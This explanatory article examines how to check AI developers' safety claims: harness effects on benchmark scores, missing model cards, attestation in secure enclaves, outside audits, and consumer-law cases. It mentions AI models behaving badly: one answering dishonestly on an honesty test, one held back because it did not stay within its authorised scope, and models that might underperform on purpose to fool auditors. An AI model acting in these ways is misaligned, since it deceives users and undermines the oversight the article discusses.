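Changing the test software can raise or lower a model's score a lot, even when the weights stay the same. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

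The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

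| Reasoning budget | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows because ARC Prize took the best result from each harness. With the same reasoning budget, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The reasoning budget changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so anyone who had used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that the budget hardly matters on this benchmark.

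ARC Prize says the harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. Both results are useful, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

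OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled Sol's score. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, but this is only a rough guide to how Sol would have done in the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI used its own harness and may have started from a different score.

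The right harness for testing a safety claim depends on the claim. A developer that says a model can't carry out a cyberattack should test it with the best features and tools that a customer or attacker could switch on, because testing with a weak harness would understate the danger. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

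### Results carried over from another version

Developers sometimes have a good reason to publish tests of an earlier checkpoint, but they still need to justify doing so. A long red-teaming exercise can continue past the last rounds of training, and repeating it for every small change would be slow. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Releases GPT-4.1 Without Safety Report*, OpenAI published a safety report in December 2024 with results for a different version from the one it had deployed.

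xAI stretched the idea further in late August 2025, when it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post by the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the reasoning in its model card. xAI wrote that the model had "weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4", and therefore presented a low risk of both malicious use and loss of control. It was relying partly on a comparison with a different model, not just an earlier checkpoint of the same one.

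The argument is reasonable for dangerous knowledge. If Grok 4 couldn't help much with a weapon, a model that knows less probably couldn't either, provided that xAI had measured the difference. The argument is much weaker for behaviour, because a less capable model can be more deceptive or easier to persuade to cause harm. For example, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1 gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, although the limit in the company's framework was 50%. xAI wrote in the card that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That bears on how many people would encounter the dishonesty, but not on how a dishonest model would behave when it writes code with little supervision.

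A developer that wants to apply a test result to a different, released version of the model should name both versions, list what changed between them and explain why those changes couldn't affect the property tested. It should also repeat part of the test on the released version, with enough new prompts to support the failure rate it claims. Without a repeat test, readers have to rely on the developer's judgement that the changes were harmless.

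### Missing and late documents

None of these comparisons is possible if the developer hasn't published a card. Three well-known releases in 2025 had this problem, and each company handled it differently.

| Model | Public release | First card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | A report was "forthcoming"; the full version would follow general release |
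| GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None planned | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | Between July 17 and August 20 | No public explanation known |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview (Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025, gives the date). On April 2, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documents were on the way. Nolan and Kahn reported this a week later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). They argued that the delay broke voluntary pledges, including one to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would have been hard to argue that the pledge didn't apply.

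Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) 22 days after releasing the model. In it, the company said that it publishes one detailed technical report for each model family, and that the 2.5 report would come after the series was generally available. That policy makes sense for a version limited to a few testers, but anyone could use this preview. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. It had not answered when Fortune asked about this in April.

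An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would get no separate system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the description was defensible. But customers can't learn from it how often GPT-4.1 gives harmful answers, and they can't use o3's results instead because o3 is a different model. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal safety results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

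xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and there was still none eight days later, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote about the omission. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, though this is the date of its last update and an earlier version may have existed. AI Lab Watch describes it as the company's first model card. Customers did have one other source. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, ran its own tests, and Microsoft's *Grok 4* page warns that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than others it had evaluated and offered.

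All three companies have since published cards more regularly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists dozens of dated entries, including Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19, 2026). OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 in 2026. xAI has published cards for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and, in April 2026, Grok 4.20. Since December 2025, xAI has stated that its safety framework complies with a California transparency law, though whether a company is legally required to publish is a separate question.

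Late publication also makes it harder to tell which version of a model a card describes. Google updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on May 9, 2025, and noted that it might revise such cards to include new evaluations as a model changed. Someone reading the card in June could therefore see results for a different version from the one released in March. The dates on Google DeepMind's list are those of the latest update, so they don't show whether a card was available on launch day, but archived copies of the page can.

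A missing card doesn't prove that the developer did no testing. It is sensible to record the release date, the date of the first card and any explanation for the delay, and to treat safety claims made in the meantime as unsupported. When a card does appear, the first thing to check is which version of the model it covers.

### How attestation works

Readers of a card must take the developer's word for which model it tested. Attestation is a technical way to reduce the need for that trust. An attestation is a signed record of the result a specific test gave on a specific model.

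This check relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make another file with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model.

The test also needs hardware that its owner can't secretly interfere with. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the operator of the machine can't read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

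1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a record of the software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check this record before they send anything.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and prompts. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that joins the hashes to the result, using a secret key that never leaves it. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
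5. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hashes with the published ones.

These steps tie a result to a model, but not to the released product. To make that second link, Schnabl and colleagues have a second enclave serve the model to the public. It hashes the weights that the developer loads and stops if they don't match the audited ones. Each user can then get a signed record with their answer, showing that it came from the audited model. Open models are easier to check because anyone can hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the hash in the test report, if the developer has published one.

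### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their procedure on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran it on ordinary processors because the enclaves they used didn't work with GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models.

| Measure | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
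| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The reported cost of using the enclave is 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the price without an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). At the reported prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It would also take 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

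The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights. The prototype therefore had its own version mismatch, which they addressed with another attestation showing that the compressed model came from the full one. That attestation doesn't prove that the two models behave identically, and the compressed model's lower accuracy suggests that they don't. The toxicity rates, about 12 and 13 answers out of 500, are too close to distinguish the models.

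Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown caused by confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with and without protection on the same machine. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% with some standard setups. Only months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described the technology as limited to one GPU, but they used up to eight together. They didn't measure the overhead of start-up or of attestation itself. Both work at Confidential.ai, so independent figures would be welcome.

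Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, then tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google kept the model's weights private, and the outside evaluators at AVERI, a research institute, kept the prompts private. Trask and colleagues report that the method worked but give no safety scores, so the trial does not show how safe Gemini is. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

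The trial still required some trust in Google. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's services helped sign and verify the attestation. Many of the researchers worked at Google. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a sceptical outsider might want another company to run the hardware.

### What a signature can prove

An attestation proves that particular code, run on particular weights, produced a particular result, but only if the hardware is sound. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, cites an attack that extracts signing keys from current enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with those keys could forge records. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host it.

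An attestation covers only what is in the signed record. If the record contains the weights but not the system prompt, the developer can change the prompt and the signature will still be valid. Some designs cover the prompt too. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties the weights, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. A Microsoft Azure service lets users verify the approved versions of the model, its system prompt and the software that runs it, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Filters, tools and the reasoning budget would also need to be in the record.

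A developer can also run many tests and publish only the good results, which would mislead readers even though every signature is genuine. Imamura suggests that whoever relies on the results should specify the required tests in advance.

A signature can't show that the right test was used. An attested result would have exposed the mismatch in the Maverick case, because the hash of the version on LMArena would have differed from the hash of the download. It would have helped little with Aurora-M, because a signed record could prove that the tuned model gave those answers to those 280 prompts, but not that the prompts were related to a government requirement.

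## Relying on outside testers and auditors

A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, runs it and decides which results to publish. Attestation can prove that the test was run, but the developer still makes those choices. Outside testers can make some of them instead if the terms of the arrangement allow it. "External testing" can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ so much in what the testers could see and say that a reader can conclude very little from the phrase alone.

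### Four kinds of outside tester

| Tester | Usual access | Who pays | Who controls publication | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red-teamers | Whatever the contract allows, often an early version | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer | Outsiders attacked some version, and the developer knows what they found |
| Government institutes | Often a pre-release version, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within terms agreed with the developer | Officials examined particular risks, which is not the same as approving the model |
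| Researchers without permission | The public product | Universities, grants or the researchers | The researchers, who may lose their accounts | A working attack shows a real flaw; silence shows little |
| Auditors of the developer's claims | Internal documents and staff as well as the model | Usually the developer or a charity | Set by contract | The claims examined held up, within the stated scope |

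What contracted red-teamers can test and publish depends largely on terms that readers seldom see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluations almost always run under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, which cover scope, access and the right to publish. Some system cards don't name the testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they were allowed to try. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned outside assessors without identifying them.

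Government institutes have tended to get deeper access. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. That is good evidence that the testing was useful, but a developer can't present it as official approval. Developers take part voluntarily, and the institutes focus on risks that matter to their governments. The UK institute publishes more than most about its methods and findings, though not everything.

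Researchers who work without permission have the least access, but they attack the product that customers use, with its safeguards on, so they are less likely to test the wrong version. They are also better placed to test account bans and abuse monitoring, because a company that knows who the testers are will probably exempt them from its normal enforcement.

### What a frontier AI audit would involve

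In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rely on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

A company's claim about its testing can be accurate even if the testing was inadequate. It might truthfully report two days of red-teaming, but an auditor might still conclude that two days was far too little.

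Audits also vary in thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
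| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

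At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing through the API, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but a good contracted red team could report much the same.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for cherry-picked results, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. The auditor might report, for example, that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. AAL-2 is the first level that directly helps someone decide whether to believe a system card, because it covers the numbers in the card.

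Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 is designed to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when a well-resourced company tries to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

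An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's flagship chatbot is well protected. The company may also run an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, or relax a filter soon after the audit. Thieves might copy the weights and run the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They therefore want auditors to examine the company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, as well as its models. They also want conclusions to lapse when the underlying facts change.

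The proposal has some large gaps:

- It deals with models whose weights are private, so much of it wouldn't apply to an open model such as Aurora-M.
- It assumes a mostly Western setting, and says little about the political difficulty of auditing companies in China.
- It describes how hard an auditor should look, but no detailed and generally accepted criteria exist for what counts as safe enough.

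They say that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist when they wrote. The closest examples were small. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first AAL-1 audits, but they concede that some other professions wouldn't call work at that level an audit.

Many of the proposal's 40-odd contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the practical problems well, and some of their employers would benefit from a larger market for audits. The proposal should be judged on its arguments, but its estimates of how quickly the field could grow deserve some caution.

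### Audit cards

Even a careful evaluation is hard to interpret if the report doesn't explain the circumstances. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to supply them. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card, and it has six fields:

1. Who the auditors are, including their expertise and background.
2. What they evaluated and why, and which changes would make the result out of date.
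3. How they carried out the evaluation and what the scores mean.
4. What access, computing power, time and money they had.
5. How the developer or sponsor selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest.
6. Who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections.

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations.

Staufer and colleagues chose these fields after reviewing 25 earlier papers and interviewing ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. They then scored 20 published reports from 2023 to 2025 on each field and principle, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports described what the evaluators tested (average 1.25) and how (1.15) reasonably well, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest.

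Only seven of the 20 reports described the resources available to the evaluators. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but just three gave their background. None stated explicitly when its findings would expire, which is a serious omission for products that can change weekly.

Thirteen of the 20 reports came from developers, so the averages partly reflect how companies write about themselves. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and all seven scored zero for disclosing how evaluators were selected and paid and whether they had conflicts of interest. The three reports that scored above zero in this field came from developers, and even these mostly described arrangements for the people who provided human baselines, not the evaluators.

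These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The scale is also coarse, and 20 reports is a small sample that predates the system cards of late 2026.

One practical objection to audit cards is that they take time to complete, and evaluators are already short of it. Another is that evaluators could fill them in falsely. Staufer and colleagues accept both points, but reply to the second that other fields deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A specific false statement is at least easier to challenge than a blank entry. The time needed seems manageable for the simplest entries, since an evaluator already knows who paid for the work and how many days it had.

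Rules have done little to fill this gap in disclosure. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, policies and other frameworks. Eight asked for or provided disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two covered access and resources.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Outside researchers can lose their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. Major developers' terms of service prohibit users from trying to produce many kinds of harmful output, which researchers have to do to test the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that researchers also feared lawsuits.

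Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could provide this by letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers, or by setting up a transparent appeals process for researchers it suspended.

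Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' own researcher-access programmes are not enough, because a company can favour people it knows or agrees with, and applicants without connections may never hear back. They also describe how legal uncertainty leads some researchers to choose milder attacks or share serious findings only with close contacts. The models then look safer in the public record than the researchers know them to be.

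The evidence for these effects is suggestive. It comes largely from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and studies that never happened are hard to count. One of the researchers, Reid Southen, also co-wrote the article they cite on suspensions.

Someone seeking help with a crime could claim to be a researcher. Having universities authorise researchers in advance prevents much of this, but it excludes capable people who don't belong to a university. The appeals route is open to more people but only helps after a suspension. Neither commitment would excuse someone who caused harm outside the agreed rules.

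The problem was still unresolved nearly two years later, when Brundage and colleagues repeated the call for safe harbours in January 2026. They extended it to auditors, who might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over an unwelcome finding. They want the protection to depend on good practice, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. They also point out that developers can act without waiting for legislation, by publishing explicit permission to test, a channel for reporting flaws and a promise not to retaliate. Someone checking a safety claim can look for these on the developer's website. If the terms forbid testing, a lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

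### Audit laws and pledges in 2026

In 2026 outside auditing became a political topic as well as a research one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

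National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes an accord under which each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the findings. The accord includes no penalties or certification, and it assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't name any auditors or specify what they must test.

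The accord is also weakly worded. Its signatories only "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. A former US official who negotiated binding national-security agreements with companies points out in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the firmer "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. A company could therefore sign the accord and hire no auditor without breaking any clear promise.

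Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could claim to have met the same commitment even if one was assessed much more rigorously than the other. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business, but her description of the gap is accurate, as anyone can confirm by reading a single page.

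Washington is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. For now, customers can't tell from a company's signature on the accord whether an audit has happened.

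Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement for monitoring a company continuously, in which auditors would see as much as ordinary employees do, or more. US regulators already embed inspectors at nuclear plants and major financial institutions.

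Embedding evaluators in a company could solve the problem of short visits, and would make it harder for the company to show outsiders only its best-behaved model. But evaluators who share an office with staff may come to share their assumptions, and as invited guests they lack the legal powers of a regulator's inspectors. The details to look for are who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can see models that the company uses only internally, and whether they can publish without its consent.

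State legislators have gone further than the accord. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that advertises an independent audit before then may well have had one, but can't present it as an annual SB 315 audit.

Two California bills addressed who should do such work. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 proposed that state-designated private bodies certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits. The legislative session for both bills ended on August 31, 2026, so anyone citing either bill should first check whether it became law and in what form.

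Protection from lawsuits is the most contentious of these ideas. It gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Dependence, short access, secrecy and scarce auditors

An auditor that depends on its clients' fees has a motive to please them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud emerged in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting, so the firm sometimes reviewed arrangements it had helped design. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't fully solve this, because an auditor may still want next year's contract. Evaluators who take no fee face a similar pressure,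 since the developer can refuse them access to its next model.

Other industries limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. That limit may be impractical for AI auditors because few companies build frontier models. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues favour urgently studying these options but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. In the meantime, a reader can give more weight to an outside tester's criticism than to its praise, because a tester that criticises a client risks losing it.

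Private evaluators are short of time as well as money, rarely getting more than a few weeks and sometimes only days. Brundage and colleagues describe technical faults that appear only after hours of testing, strict limits on the number of queries, and models that change partway through an evaluation. Short access is still useful for finding flaws, because one successful attack is informative however little time it took. It does much less to show that a model has no serious flaws, so evaluators who find none should always report how many days they had and how many attempts they made.

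Developers have good reasons to keep some test results confidential. Detailed results on biological weapons could help someone build one, and developers have legitimate trade secrets. But a developer can also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR has done something close to this by reading an unredacted safety document and then commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This gives readers more than the developer's word to rely on, though they still have to trust METR.

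The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If laws and pledges increase demand for audits faster than people can learn the work, the audits will likely be quick and shallow.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics to take part, and letting a lead auditor assemble specialists from several organisations. Desai adds that accountants and security assessors are experienced in examining controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave, but neither group is qualified to assess everything. She cites a joint service from a US accountants' body and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a conventional security examination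 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These measures should help with ordinary business systems fairly soon, but it is less clear that they can produce enough people able to spot a frontier model deliberately underperforming on a test.

### When an internal test stops a release

A developer's internal tests sometimes have more effect than outside testing. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The tests examined alignment, which is whether a model does what people intend, and the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

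OpenAI gave up a product launch over the result, which is a stronger sign of serious testing than a long description of effort would be. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024, no developer had decided against release. A reader assessing any company's internal tests can look for similar evidence, such as a delayed launch, a withdrawn feature or a safeguard added after a particular finding.

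One decision isn't enough to show how reliable the process is. OpenAI designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided how to respond, and outsiders don't know how many worrying results it has judged acceptable. An auditor with access to its past release decisions could find out. The decision also doesn't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI documented in November and which needs its own test results.

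## When a false safety claim breaks the law

Consumer law already covers many AI safety claims, because it applies to almost anything a seller tells buyers about a product. Few laws deal specifically with AI safety claims, but newer AI laws add duties for the largest developers.

### The reasonable-basis rule

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

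The FTC also expects sellers to have evidence for a factual claim about a product before they make it, a requirement called substantiation. The rule dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. The seller needs a "reasonable basis" for the claim, and how much evidence that takes depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would consider enough.

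A seller that mentions its evidence must have at least as much evidence as it advertises. Buyers take "tests show" to mean that someone ran tests. A company selling access to a "red-teamed" model would therefore need records of an actual red-teaming exercise, not just confidence in its safety tuning.

Under this rule, even a true claim can break the law if the seller was guessing, because it had no reasonable basis when it made the claim. Outsiders can rarely see what evidence a company has, but the FTC can demand it in an investigation.

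### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The company advertised accuracy of over 98% across all types of AI-generated text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Its website also said the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia, essays and more.

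The FTC alleged that the model Workado used had been trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. According to a passage of the complaint reproduced in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), Workado had not created, trained or fine-tuned the model, and had never tested whether "the same accuracy rate" would hold for the kind of text its customers submitted. CyberScoop reports that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

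This is close to relabelling. The 98% may have been roughly right for academic abstracts, but Workado presented it as evidence about a different task. On non-academic text, the FTC put the figure at about 53%. (Its documents differ on whether this was accuracy on general content or the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. A coin toss would score 50% on either.)

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The provisions the FTC lists do not include a fine. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence and describe it on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement. Most of these duties last 20 years.

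### IntelliVision's face recognition

In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed that the software had no gender or racial bias and was trained on millions of faces from around the world. According to the FTC, the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and the company had created variants of those images. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims about bias and for its claim that photos and videos couldn't fool the system.

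The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups. To make claims about either, the company needs competent and reliable testing. It must also record details such as the test method and the number of images and people, and those last two numbers would have revealed the problem with the training claim.

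Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and soon afterwards its chairman, supported the case but wrote separately about the word "bias". People disagree about what makes software biased, and he didn't think unequal error rates necessarily showed bias. But IntelliVision hadn't said what it meant by the word, so he thought it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. "Red-teamed" is at least as ambiguous, so by Ferguson's reasoning, a seller that uses the word without explaining it may need evidence for what an ordinary buyer would take it to mean.

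### Pieces Technologies and hospital summaries

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. At least four major Texas hospitals used its AI product, which summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

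The advertised rate would be hard to establish. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Someone qualified would have to compare each summary with the patient's record.

The settlement lasts five years and includes no fine. If Pieces advertises a performance figure, it must either define the measure and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. These terms help people checking the company's claims more than a small fine would have, because they can judge whether a figure is meaningful once they know what counts as "severe".

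### The FTC's approach since 2025

Under President Trump, the FTC has continued to bring cases about false AI claims, and it made the Workado order final in August 2025. But it has become more reluctant to hold a company responsible for what customers might do with its tool. In 2024, it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews, because users could post fake ones. Ferguson dissented, and in December 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. It cited the administration's AI Action Plan and concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements.

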